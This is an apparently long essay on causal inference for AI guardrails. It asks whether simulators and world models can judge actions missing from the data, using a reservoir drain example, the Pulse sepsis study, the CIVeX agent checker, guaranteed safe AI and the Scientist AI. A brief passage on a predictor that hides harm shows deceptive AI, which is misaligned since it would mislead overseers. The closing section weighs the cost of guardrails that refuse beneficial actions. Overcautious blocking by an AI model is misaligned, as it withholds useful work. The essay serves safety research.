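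Even an independence that truly holds for the actions already tried may not hold for a new one. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues note that we can only assume that it extends to untried actions. In the operators' logs, once the weather and the gate setting are known, the amount of water in the embankment's soil may be unrelated to floods, but during a rapid drain it could determine whether the embankment fails.

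### Two estimates of one effect

Sometimes the assumptions permit two ways of calculating the same effect, which should agree. Suppose the reservoir's logs include a forecast that predicted half the storms and gave no false alarms, while the operators knew about every storm. Developers who adjust for the forecast will estimate the flood risk from opening the gates at 29.7%. Suppose also that repairs sometimes forced the gates open, at times unrelated to the weather. Floods followed in about 11.6% of those periods, well below the first estimate.

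The disagreement shows that at least one estimate depends on a false assumption, but it doesn't show which one. In this case, the operators knew more than the forecast contained, but the estimates could also have disagreed if the repair crews had worked mainly in the dry season.

Agreement between two estimates is good evidence only if they could have gone wrong in different ways. *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (Cao, 2026) gives an example of two estimates that agree because they share an assumption. The paper studies digital twins, which are simulations of how a particular real system would respond to actions. Its digital twins simulate the weight of patients on obesity drugs, who may continue, stop or switch treatment.

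In simulated data, four twins' estimates spanned 0.66 percentage points of weight loss. Cao corrected each estimate with a model of how likely patients were to continue or stop treatment, given their history, and the spread shrank to 0.03 points. The correction works if that model is right and the history contains everything that influenced both the decisions and the outcomes. If the history omits one of those influences, the four corrected estimates can agree closely and all be wrong.

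### Stability across settings

A mechanism should stay the same when other parts of the system change. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turns this idea into a method for finding causes. The method tests every set of candidate variables and keeps the sets whose relation to the outcome is the same in every setting. It identifies the variables common to all of these sets as causes.

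Suppose the reservoir's logs include the weather and cover three decades. Storms became twice as common in the second decade, and in the third, new operators opened the gates in only half of all storms. The flood rates would be:

| Periods with | First decade | Second decade | Third decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates open | 35.2% | 43.1% | 38.9% |
| Gates closed | 7.0% | 10.2% | 25.3% |
| Storm | 53.0% | 53.0% | 65.0% |
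| Calm weather | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Storm, gates open | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Storm, gates closed | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Calm, gates open | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Calm, gates closed | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The second decade is enough to show that the rates of 35.2% and 7.0% are misleading, because predictions from the gates alone no longer hold. But predictions from the weather alone still hold, so the method can't yet determine whether the gates matter. That requires the third decade, when the operators change their rule and only the weather and the gates together give stable predictions.

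If no set of variables gives stable predictions, either the logs lack a cause or the flood mechanism has changed, perhaps because someone widened the river. Peters and colleagues prove that the set of true causes will be among the surviving sets with high probability. In its basic form, this guarantee requires that the changes between settings didn't directly affect the outcome and that no hidden factor influences both the outcome and its candidate causes.

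Stable predictions are weak evidence if the settings hardly differed. If storms had been equally common in every decade and the operators had kept to their rule, the rates for open and closed gates would have stayed at 35.2% and 7.0% and passed the test. The test also covers only the conditions in the logs, so thirty years of stable flood rates at ordinary outflows would not show how the embankment responds to a much faster outflow.

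### Effects that should be zero

Developers can also use a negative control, which means checking whether an action appears to affect something they know it doesn't affect. Suppose the town loses power in 30% of stormy periods and 1% of calm ones. In the operators' logs, power cuts would then occur in 21.1% of periods with open gates and 1.8% of those with closed gates. Opening the gates doesn't cause power cuts, so something else must link the two, and it may also link the gates to floods.

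Epidemiologists have found serious errors this way. In 2006, Lisa Jackson and colleagues compared death rates among older people who had and hadn't had a flu vaccine. Vaccinated people were much less likely to die even before flu season, when the vaccine couldn't have been protecting them from flu. Much of the vaccine's apparent benefit in such comparisons therefore came from differences between the people who got vaccinated and those who didn't.

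A negative control can detect only hidden factors that affect the control outcome. If the town's power lines ran underground, storms wouldn't cause power cuts, and the test would show nothing wrong even though the logs would be just as misleading about floods. When a negative control reveals a hidden factor, the size of the apparent effect on the control outcome doesn't directly measure the error in the effect one cares about.

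*The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) proposes a related check for simulators, which is to compare a simulator's accuracy under two conditions known to have the same effect, such as two identical placebos. For the reservoir, the conditions could be opening the gates by hand and opening them to the same position by motor. If the simulator does well on one and badly on the other, its accuracy on one action is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Doing equally well on both is much weaker evidence that its accuracy would carry over to a rapid drain, because a rapid drain differs from an ordinary opening of the gates far more than opening them by motor differs from opening them by hand.

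### Past randomised trials

Laudy bounds a simulator's error when the treatment changes. If the error on the treatment that people received is ε, the error on a different treatment is at most ε + δ, where δ is a penalty for the change. Laudy expects δ to be small for two doses of the same drug and possibly large for a treatment unlike anything in the simulator's training data, and warns that the assumption behind this bound "can fail silently". For the rapid drain, δ could be very large even if ε were zero.

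A past randomised trial gives some evidence about δ for the treatments it compared. Suppose the operators once set the gates by coin toss for 200 periods. On average, 12 of 100 periods with open gates and 20 of 100 with closed gates would have ended in floods. A model that exactly reproduces the flood frequencies in the ordinary logs for both actions would predict 35 and 7, so the trial would show that it's wrong about the actions' effects.

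If a model's predictions differ from a trial's results, developers should check whether the trial took place under the conditions the model assumes before concluding that the model is wrong. If storms were unusually rare during the trial's 200 periods, even a correct model would predict too many floods unless its inputs included the lower storm rate.

A model can also match a trial's average effect but be wrong about the effect in particular conditions. Opening the gates lowers the flood risk by 30 percentage points in storms and by 3 points in calm weather, or 8.4 points on average. A model that predicts a reduction of 8.4 points in all weather would agree with the trial's average but greatly underestimate the benefit in storms. Developers can catch this by comparing the model's predictions with the trial's results separately for each kind of weather, if the trial recorded the weather and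 was large enough.

### Combinations already tried

Assumptions about how actions combine may also have testable consequences. In the earlier factor model of the spillway, gates and pumps, no factor included both the spillway and the pumps. The operators had tried only the six settings that don't use those two together, which leaves no spare data for checking the assumption.

Now suppose an old experiment turns up in which the operators used the spillway and the pumps with the gates closed. Suppose also that, with the gates closed, the water falls below the warning mark 5% of the time if everything else is off, 10% with the pumps and 20% with the spillway. The odds of success are then 1/19, 1/9 and 1/4. Under the model, the odds with both the pumps and the spillway must be

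(1/9 × 1/4) / (1/19) = 19/36

which is a probability of 34.5%. If the old experiment shows a success rate of 15% over many trials, the spillway and the pumps interact, and the developers can no longer rely on the formula for using all three together.

A success rate near 34.5% would support the assumption, but only with the gates closed. If the three outlets discharge into a channel that backs up only when all of them are in use, the model would pass this test but still predict the wrong result for using all three together, which nobody has tried.

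The test may also be too weak to detect a real interaction. With 100 trials and a measured rate of 34.5%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 45%. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues acknowledge that tests for interactions may have low power. They mention the option of assuming that complicated interactions are absent unless the data give evidence for them. This makes the model easier to use, but it is risky for a safety check because there may simply be too little data to reveal an interaction.

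### Why data can refute a simulator but not certify it

The tests so far check particular assumptions, but Cornish and colleagues test whether a whole digital twin is wrong, without assuming anything about hidden causes.

They call a twin interventionally correct if, for nearly every starting condition and for every sequence of actions, its outputs have the same distribution as the outcomes that would occur if someone imposed those actions. The twin has to give the right probabilities, but it doesn't have to predict what will happen to a particular patient. The right probabilities are enough for planning and are also what a guardrail needs.

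Their example of how ordinary validation can mislead is a fleet of cars. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but makes one with old pads skid. The drivers know how old their pads are, so only those with new pads brake hard, but the records don't include the age of the pads. A twin that behaves as if every car had new pads will therefore match the records, while a correct twin, which allows for the skids that hard braking would cause across the whole fleet, will look less accurate.

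Cornish and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, observational data can never establish that a twin is correct. When people didn't always follow a sequence of actions, the data don't record what it would have led to in the cases where they did something else. At least two different accounts of the sequence's effects therefore fit the data, even if the data are unlimited, and a twin that is correct under one is wrong under the other.

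Certification is possible in principle if no hidden factor influences both the actions and the outcomes. This holds if the actions are randomised, or if the recorded past and the chosen action determine exactly what happens next, because a hidden factor then has nothing left to influence. Cornish and colleagues think the second condition may be reasonable for some low-level physical and engineering systems, but rarely for typical records of processes that involve chance.

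Their alternative is to try to disprove hypotheses that must be true if the twin is correct. The worst-case bounds provide such hypotheses. If the average outcome of an action cannot exceed some limit, however strong the confounding, and the twin predicts a higher average, the twin is wrong. A prediction within the bounds may be right or wrong.

### The Pulse study

Cornish and colleagues used this method in their study of sepsis patients. The simulator was the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source model of the human body. The team used 583 of the 11,677 patients to choose what to test and the other 11,094 for the tests.

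Each test concerned a course of treatment, a physiological quantity such as heart rate, and a group of patients defined by sex, age and whether the quantity had been high or low so far. The team ran Pulse on 26,115 simulated patients and checked whether its average for the group was below the lower bound or above the upper one. There were 721 combinations of treatment, quantity and group, with two hypotheses for each, or 1,442 in total. To keep the bounds finite, the team limited each quantity to the range between the 20th and 80th percentiles of comparable records. They also corrected for the number of tests, so that the chance of any false rejection was at most 5%.

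The team rejected 85 hypotheses. These involved ten quantities according to the paper's text, but nine according to its table of results. Chloride in the blood accounted for 24 rejections, sodium for 21, potassium for 13 and skin temperature for ten. Pulse's predictions were consistently too low for chloride and skin temperature, and too high for sodium and glucose. The team rejected none of the 334 hypotheses about heart rate and breathing rate.

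When the team repeated the study without tracking patients' condition or dividing them into groups, the bounds were wider, so they rejected only 22 of 690 hypotheses.

These rejections are strong evidence that Pulse, as the team ran it, doesn't match these patients, but they don't show why. The version in the study let users set a patient's initial heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure, but it started ten other quantities, including sodium and chloride, at default values. Those ten account for 83 of the 85 rejections, so some of the errors may come from the starting values rather than the simulated response to treatment. The team also gave each simulated patient the median of a dose range, while the real patients received various doses within that range.

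The 1,357 hypotheses that weren't rejected aren't evidence that Pulse is right. When the team used a less conservative statistical method, which is only approximately valid, the number of rejections rose from 85 to 281.

Comparing Pulse directly with the records would sometimes have been misleading. For one course of treatment, its predictions of bicarbonate in the blood were close to the recorded averages, but the test rejected its prediction for the first hour. For another course, the gap was wider, yet the test rejected nothing. This can happen because the bounds are narrower for common treatments than for rare ones. The same problem arose with glucose, where two comparisons looked almost identical but the test rejected Pulse's prediction in only one of them.

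### Refuting models of the reservoir

The same method gives these results for predictions about the reservoir, using only the operators' original logs:

| Predicted flood risk | Range the logs allow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 35.2% if the agent opens the gates | 9.2% to 83.2% | Survives |
| 7.0% if the agent keeps them closed | 5.2% to 31.2% | Survives |
| 50% if the agent keeps them closed | 5.2% to 31.2% | Refuted |
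| 1% if the agent drains rapidly | 0% to 100% | Survives |
| 90% if the agent drains rapidly | 0% to 100% | Survives |

A model that repeats the frequencies in the log makes the first two predictions and passes the test, although it ranks the two actions in the wrong order. The prediction of 50% fails because floods would have been less common than that with the gates always closed, even if closing them would have led to a flood in every period when they were actually open.

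Refuting a very bad prediction takes little data. With the inequality that Cornish and colleagues used, and unlimited runs of the model, about 53 periods of typical logs would be enough to reject the prediction of 50%. Rejecting a prediction of 33%, which is also outside the range, would take about 5,700.

If the logs include the weather, the developers can test predictions for storms separately. The operators opened the gates in 90% of storms, so the flood risk from opening them in a storm must be between 45% and 55%. A model that predicts 60% for storms and 2% for calm weather would be wrong about storms, even though its overall prediction of 13.6% would be well within the original range. Dividing patients into groups helped in the same way in the Pulse study.

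None of this helps with the rapid drain, because its range includes any probability a model might predict. For this reason, the procedure Cornish and colleagues designed never rejects a prediction about a sequence of actions that is missing from the data.

No test of the existing data can distinguish the two models of the drain, which put the flood risk at 1% and 90%. A test is a rule for deciding, for each possible set of data, whether to reject a model. The two models give every possible set of existing data the same probability, so any such rule is equally likely to reject either of them. This applies to tests of independence, stability and negative controls, and to trials of open and closed gates.

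### Refutation with the help of a mechanism

To refute a prediction about the drain, engineers have to assume something that connects the drain to what they already know. Cao's study of weight-loss drugs shows how they could state explicitly how strong such an assumption is. Patients who have lost a lot of weight without side effects may almost never stop treatment at six months. If none of them do, the data alone are consistent with any average outcome of stopping then, as with the rapid drain.

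Cao's twins therefore combine equations for how the body gains and loses energy with a learned correction for whatever the equations miss. A number ε limits the size of this correction. Each value of ε gives a range of predictions, made by all the twins that fit the data and stay within the limit. If ε is zero and the data determine the equations' parameters, the range is a single prediction. As ε grows, the range widens until it is as wide as the worst-case bounds. Developers of such hybrid models often penalise departures from the equations during training, so their choice of penalty is in effect a choice of how far to trust the equations for patients unlike any in the data.

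As a simplified example, suppose equations for soil and water pressure predict a 75% flood risk after the reservoir is drained rapidly, and the engineers are confident that this is within 20 percentage points of the truth. That gives a range of 55% to 95%, which rules out the model that predicts 1% and keeps the one that predicts 90%. If the engineers thought the equations could be wrong by 75 points, neither model would be ruled out, even though the logs are the same.

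Existing data can show when the engineers trust their equations too much. Cao uses back-testing, which compares earlier predictions with what happened once new kinds of patient began to follow a strategy. In every simulation, this test rejected the assumption that the equations were exact. The predicted ranges contained the true answer for every value of ε that the test didn't reject. An extrapolation that used no equations was wrong by half a percentage point of weight loss.

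The engineers could do the same with old logs by fitting their equations to the years when outflow stayed low, predicting what happened in later years when it was higher, and seeing how large an error they need to allow for. This would give a minimum for ε but no maximum, since the agent proposes a rate that isn't on record. To rule out even one prediction about the drain, the engineers must assume a maximum or obtain new data.

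## Trying an action on a small scale, or declining it

The two models of the rapid drain make the same predictions for every existing record, but very different predictions for what happens when someone drains the reservoir. A trial would therefore be far more informative than longer logs, but it is hard to find one that is both safe and relevant.

### What one trial is worth

Yu constructs a simple case to show what a trial can add. An agent chooses between two actions. Everyone on record chose the first, which gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives a reward of 1 in one possible world and 0 in another. The records are identical in both worlds, so a learner that has only the records must choose the second action with the same probability p in both.

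Regret is the gap between the best available payoff and the payoff the agent gets. It averages (1 − p)/2 in the first world and p/2 in the second, and the larger of these is at least 1/4 for any p. A system that imitates the records sets p = 0, so its worst-case regret is 1/2. A single trial of the second action reveals which world the agent is in, and after that the agent can choose the better action and have zero regret.

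The theorem leaves out the loss from the trial itself, which is 1/2 in the bad world. That loss is relatively small if the choice comes up often. Over 100 choices, an agent that starts with a trial loses at most 1/2 in total, while one that relies on the records throughout loses at least 25 in whichever of the two worlds is worse for it.

The rapid drain is a much less favourable case. If the engineers consider the two models equally likely, a full-scale trial has a 45.5% chance of flooding the town. Even if the trial caused no flood, the dangerous model would still have a probability of about 9%, down from 50%.

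### From a small trial to the full action

Suppose the engineers instead let out 5% of the water over a week. Both models predict no harm, so finding no harm wouldn't help decide between them. Inferring the effect of the full drain from this pilot is a transport problem, so it requires a mechanism that works the same way in both drains.

That requirement fails if there is a threshold between the pilot and the full action. The embankment slides only when the pressure left in the soil exceeds what the slope can bear, so any number of gentler drains may cause no slide. Similarly, restarting 1% of a company's servers may be harmless even if restarting all of them at once would overload the database they share.

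Harm can also appear after the engineers have stopped monitoring. A crack may take weeks to open, and nobody may miss a deleted log file until an auditor asks for it a year later. A trial protects people by letting them stop after a bad result, but this doesn't help if the first bad result is a breached embankment.

A better trial would lower the water only slightly, but fast, with pressure sensors in the embankment. Suppose the first model predicts that the soil pressure will fall within an hour, and the second predicts that it will hardly fall in a day. The sensor readings could distinguish the models even though neither predicts that the trial will cause a flood. The engineers would still need soil mechanics to predict the effects of the full drain from the measured pressures.

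### Expanding the flight envelope

Test pilots have long dealt with a similar problem. A new aircraft should be safe within a planned range of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres, called its envelope, but nobody has flown it there yet. The test team starts well inside the envelope and moves outwards in small steps, a practice called envelope expansion.

One danger is flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can tear off a wing. At each speed, the crew shakes the structure and engineers measure the damping, which is how quickly the vibration dies away. They compare it with their model's prediction and estimate the damping at the next speed before letting the pilot fly at that speed.

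Suppose the damping is 6% at 300 knots, 5% at 320 and 4% at 340. If the trend continues, it will be 3% at 360 knots, which is the limit if the team has set 3% as its minimum. If the model had predicted 4% at 340 knots but the team had measured 3.2%, the team would stop there and find out why, even though 3.2% is above the minimum. These stopping rules are most useful if the team writes them down before the flight, when nobody is under pressure to finish the test.

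The method works because damping usually falls before the wing fails, and the pilot can then slow down. It can still go wrong, and a Junkers Ju 90 crashed during flutter tests in 1938. Damping can collapse within a few knots, so American rules for large aeroplanes require tests to show adequate damping up to the highest test speed and no large, rapid loss of damping near it.

Engineers could expand the reservoir's envelope in the same way, raising the outflow a little at a time, waiting for delayed effects, and stopping if the slope moved or the soil pressure differed from the prediction. But the risks add up. Twenty steps that each have a 0.5% chance of causing a breach together have a 9.5% chance of causing one.

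### Trials until the models agree

Engineers also need to know when further small trials would teach them nothing. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, give a procedure with an exact stopping rule. It starts with a set of candidate models that all fit the observations. Each intervention has a cost, which grows with its distance from the observed state of the system. The investigators then repeat these steps:

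1. Find an intervention within a cost limit on which some of the remaining candidates disagree.
2. Carry it out on the real system.
3. Discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result.

They stop when the remaining candidates all predict the same effects for every intervention within the limit. If the true model was among the original candidates, it is one of those remaining, so these predictions must be correct, even for interventions nobody tried.

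The certificate doesn't cover interventions beyond the limit. If the limit allows only slow drains, and the investigators record only floods, the trials can't rule out either the 1% or the 90% model. Choosing the trials more cleverly wouldn't help. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that certifying all interventions up to a limit requires at least as much experimentation as separating the true model from its hardest rival within that limit. Pressure sensors help because the models predict different readings in a small-scale trial.

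The team tested the procedure on neural networks that take an image of three handwritten digits as input. The first digit determines which of the other two matters, and the correct output is 1 if that digit is at least 5. In the observed images, large digits were close to red and small ones close to green, so a network could produce the correct output using either shape or colour. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on held-out images. When they edited a single digit, the researchers found that the networks' outputs differed from the correct output for the digits' shapes 26% of the time.

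On 18 networks with a simpler internal structure, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify their responses to small colour changes. The certificate was correct in all 1,728 runs where the true model was among the candidates.

Three of the networks contained a bypass that none of the candidate models included. When the researchers could intervene inside these networks as well as on the images, 97% of runs at the higher cost limit ended with a false certificate. The procedure missed the error because it only tries interventions for which the candidates' predictions differ, and the candidates were all wrong in the same way. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of the false certificates.

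By the team's formula, if the surviving models are wrong about 1% of interventions, the engineers would have to try about 300 random interventions to have a 95% chance of finding an error. They can't do that with interventions that might destroy an embankment, so they would need other grounds for believing that their list of candidate models included the true one.

### Deciding while the models disagree

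If no safe trial can separate the two models of the drain, a guardrail still has to approve or reject it. One approach is to average the models' predictions. If w is the probability of the dangerous model, the average flood risk is

0.90w + 0.01(1 − w)

The risk exceeds the 15% threshold when w is above 15.7%. The logs can't change w, because both models fit them equally well. An engineer who starts with w = 5% gets a risk of 5.5% and approves the drain, while a colleague who starts with 30% gets 27.7% and rejects it.

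A worst-case rule rejects the drain whatever w is. But people can imagine a disastrous model of almost any untried action, so the rule needs some limit on which models count. The 2024 paper on Bayesian oracles provides a softer limit with its cautious theory, the one with the greatest product of plausibility and predicted harm. At w = 5%, this product is 0.045 for the dangerous model and 0.0095 for the safe one, so the guardrail uses the dangerous model and rejects the drain. It would use the safe model only if w were below about 1.1%.

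Suppose the alternative to draining rapidly is to open the gates, with a flood risk of 11.6%. Never draining rapidly forgoes a reduction of 10.6 percentage points if the drain is safe, while draining adds 78.4 points if it is dangerous. An agent that instead minimises its worst-case regret would choose at random, with a probability of about 12% of draining. This only lowers the worst-case regret from 10.6 to 9.3 points, and a town would have good reason to refuse to leave the decision to chance.

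### Execute, reject, experiment or abstain

A guardrail can also have more than two verdicts. Rovai (2026), in *CIVeX*, presents a checker for AI agents that use software tools. Developers give CIVeX a causal diagram of the workflow and data on past actions, and it returns one of four verdicts:

- Execute, if the action's effect is identifiable, a cautious estimate of the benefit is high enough and the cost is within a limit.
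- Reject, if the effect is identifiable but the estimate is too low or the cost too high.
- Experiment, if the effect isn't identifiable but the action is cheap and reversible.
- Abstain, if the effect isn't identifiable and the action is expensive or irreversible.

Each approval comes with a certificate that an auditor can check later. The certificate contains the diagram, the assumptions, the argument for identifiability, the estimated effect with a lower confidence bound, a fingerprint of the data and a limit on risk.

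Rovai's example is an agent that wants to add an index to a database table to speed up searches. The numbers of searches and writes affect both whether people add an index and how much time it saves. Adjusting for these numbers gives an estimated saving of 3.10 milliseconds, with a 95% lower bound of 2.85. The cost is 0.05, below the limit of 0.5, so the verdict is "execute". If the diagram also contained a hidden common cause, the verdict would be "experiment" or "abstain".

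CIVeX is guaranteed to approve a harmful action in at most 5% of cases, provided that the diagram is correct, positivity holds, cases don't affect one another and the confidence bound is valid. The 5% is a share of all proposals, so if CIVeX approved only a tenth of them, up to half of the approved actions could be harmful without breaking the guarantee. "Harmful" refers to the average effect, which can be good even if an action occasionally causes a disaster.

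None of the four verdicts depends on a test for positivity. If the diagram and the data included the weather, the effect of a rapid drain would count as identifiable even though the data contained no rapid drains. Developers would have to check separately that the proposed action appears in the data.

Rovai tested CIVeX on 1,890 simulated cases, including database changes, server restarts and log deletions. In 840 of them, Rovai made a hidden cause strong enough that harmful actions looked beneficial and beneficial ones looked harmful.

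| | Moderate confounding | Reversed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the action was beneficial | 49.7% | 54.5% |
| Beneficial actions CIVeX executed, as a share of all cases | 29.6% | 39.4% |
| Harmful actions CIVeX executed | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful actions executed by a policy gate that ignored the diagram | 0% | 28.3% |
| Average score with perfect knowledge | 2.90 | 2.76 |
| CIVeX's average score | 2.29 | 2.23 |
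| CIVeX's average score without experiments | 2.04 | 0.99 |
| Average score for always abstaining | 1.43 | 0.99 |

With moderate confounding, the policy gate did better than CIVeX and made no mistakes. Its failures in the other cases show that ignoring hidden causes can be dangerous, but they don't establish how often such reversals occur in real workflows.

Without experiments, CIVeX did no better in the reversed cases than a system that refused everything. All of its advantage there came from simulated randomised trials that were unbiased and safe. A real agent would have to run such trials itself and deal with their problems of scale and delay.

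Rovai also gave CIVeX incorrect diagrams, and it still executed no harmful actions. But these diagrams listed recorded causes as hidden, which makes the checker more cautious. The test didn't include diagrams that leave out a real hidden cause, and those would make the checker overconfident.

### Guaranteed safe AI and the Scientist AI

Guaranteed safe AI would apply a similar check to AI systems in general. Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier to prove that a system meets a safety specification, or to bound the probability that it doesn't, relative to a world model. The model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the possible effects rather than leave any out.

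They rank ways of obtaining such a model by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data and the system |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models made by people |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
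| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical law |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

A video model validated on recorded footage would be at level 1. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest learning a probability distribution over causal theories for systems too complex to model by hand. Because human behaviour is especially hard to predict, the model could list people's possible responses without giving them probabilities. The verifier would then have to show that the system is safe under all of them.

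One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is plausible for deliberate plans, but an agent without an accurate model can still breach an embankment by accident. And even if an AI has an accurate model, its developers may not have one they can check.

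Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs apply to models rather than to the world, and that the most serious threats involve systems nobody can model or measure in enough detail. An example in Dalrymple and colleagues' own paper shows how small model errors can weaken a safety guarantee. If a model has a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof about n steps guarantees safety with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, that is 37%. We can't determine ε for an action that is missing from the records by validating the model on those records.

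The Scientist AI belongs to the same family and would have a world model at about level 2. Bengio and colleagues describe a predictor that approximates a Bayesian posterior over causal models, with a prior that favours short descriptions. It would average the two models of the drain, so its answer would depend on the prior.

The main safety theorem in their July 2026 paper addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that systematically hides harm. The paper argues that such a predictor would need many coordinated errors, which are very unlikely to arise by chance. But a single honest mistake could lead to a flood after a rapid drain, and the paper explicitly excludes honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. It also warns that the predictor may be overconfident about rare queries, much as established scientific theories have failed when experiments reached untested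 conditions.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues), a non-technical overview from the research organisation LawZero, explains that the system wouldn't look for an experiment to decide between two equally supported theories. This is deliberate, because a goal of resolving uncertainty would give the system a reason to act on the world. People, or some other part of the system, would therefore have to propose the trials. The predictor could help assess whether a trial was safe, but its assessment would rest on the same uncertain models.

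As of late 2026, the Scientist AI is still under development. The July paper sets out requirements for turning raw text into facts and attributed claims, but doesn't give a finished algorithm. Fornasiere and colleagues say that LawZero is testing the components at increasing scales, and that how to get accurate answers about the effects of the predictor's own outputs is still an open problem.

Other researchers are testing whether existing language models meet one of the design's requirements. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether their probabilities obey the law of total probability,

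P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z)

where z is an unstated fact that the model must infer from the context. A model that gives each account of the embankment a 50% probability should put the flood risk from a rapid drain at 45.5%. But a model that is certain of the safe account and predicts 1% is just as coherent, so passing such a test wouldn't show that the prediction was right.

### The cost of declining

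A guardrail that declines whenever it can't identify an effect will block many useful actions. In Rovai's tests, CIVeX missed 40% of the beneficial actions with moderate confounding and 28% in the reversed cases. The scoring treated a missed benefit as 30% as bad as an equally large harm. CIVeX still beat always declining when Rovai varied this figure from 0% to 100%, but it could run free experiments.

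Declining can also be dangerous. If a storm is coming and the gates are closed, the flood risk is 80% if the agent does nothing and 50% if it opens them. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an output is the conservative choice. They say situations where it isn't need separate analysis, and that a guardrail for an agent needs a cautious default action.

Choosing that default is also a causal question. Using the worst-case bounds from the operators' original logs, developers can't even tell whether open or closed gates are safer, so they may need to run a trial of these familiar actions before deciding what the agent should do when it declines an unfamiliar one.

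Refusing to test an action can also do harm. If the rapid drain is safe, using it instead of opening the gates would prevent about 10.6 floods in every 100 periods. If the engineers think there is an even chance that it is safe, the expected number of floods prevented is 5.3, while the twenty-step test has a 9.5% chance of breaching the embankment. If a breach counts as one flood, the test is clearly worthwhile. But a breach could kill far more people than an ordinary flood and leave the town without a reservoir. If the town considers a breach more than about 56 times as bad as a flood, the expected benefit over those 100 periods doesn't justify the test.
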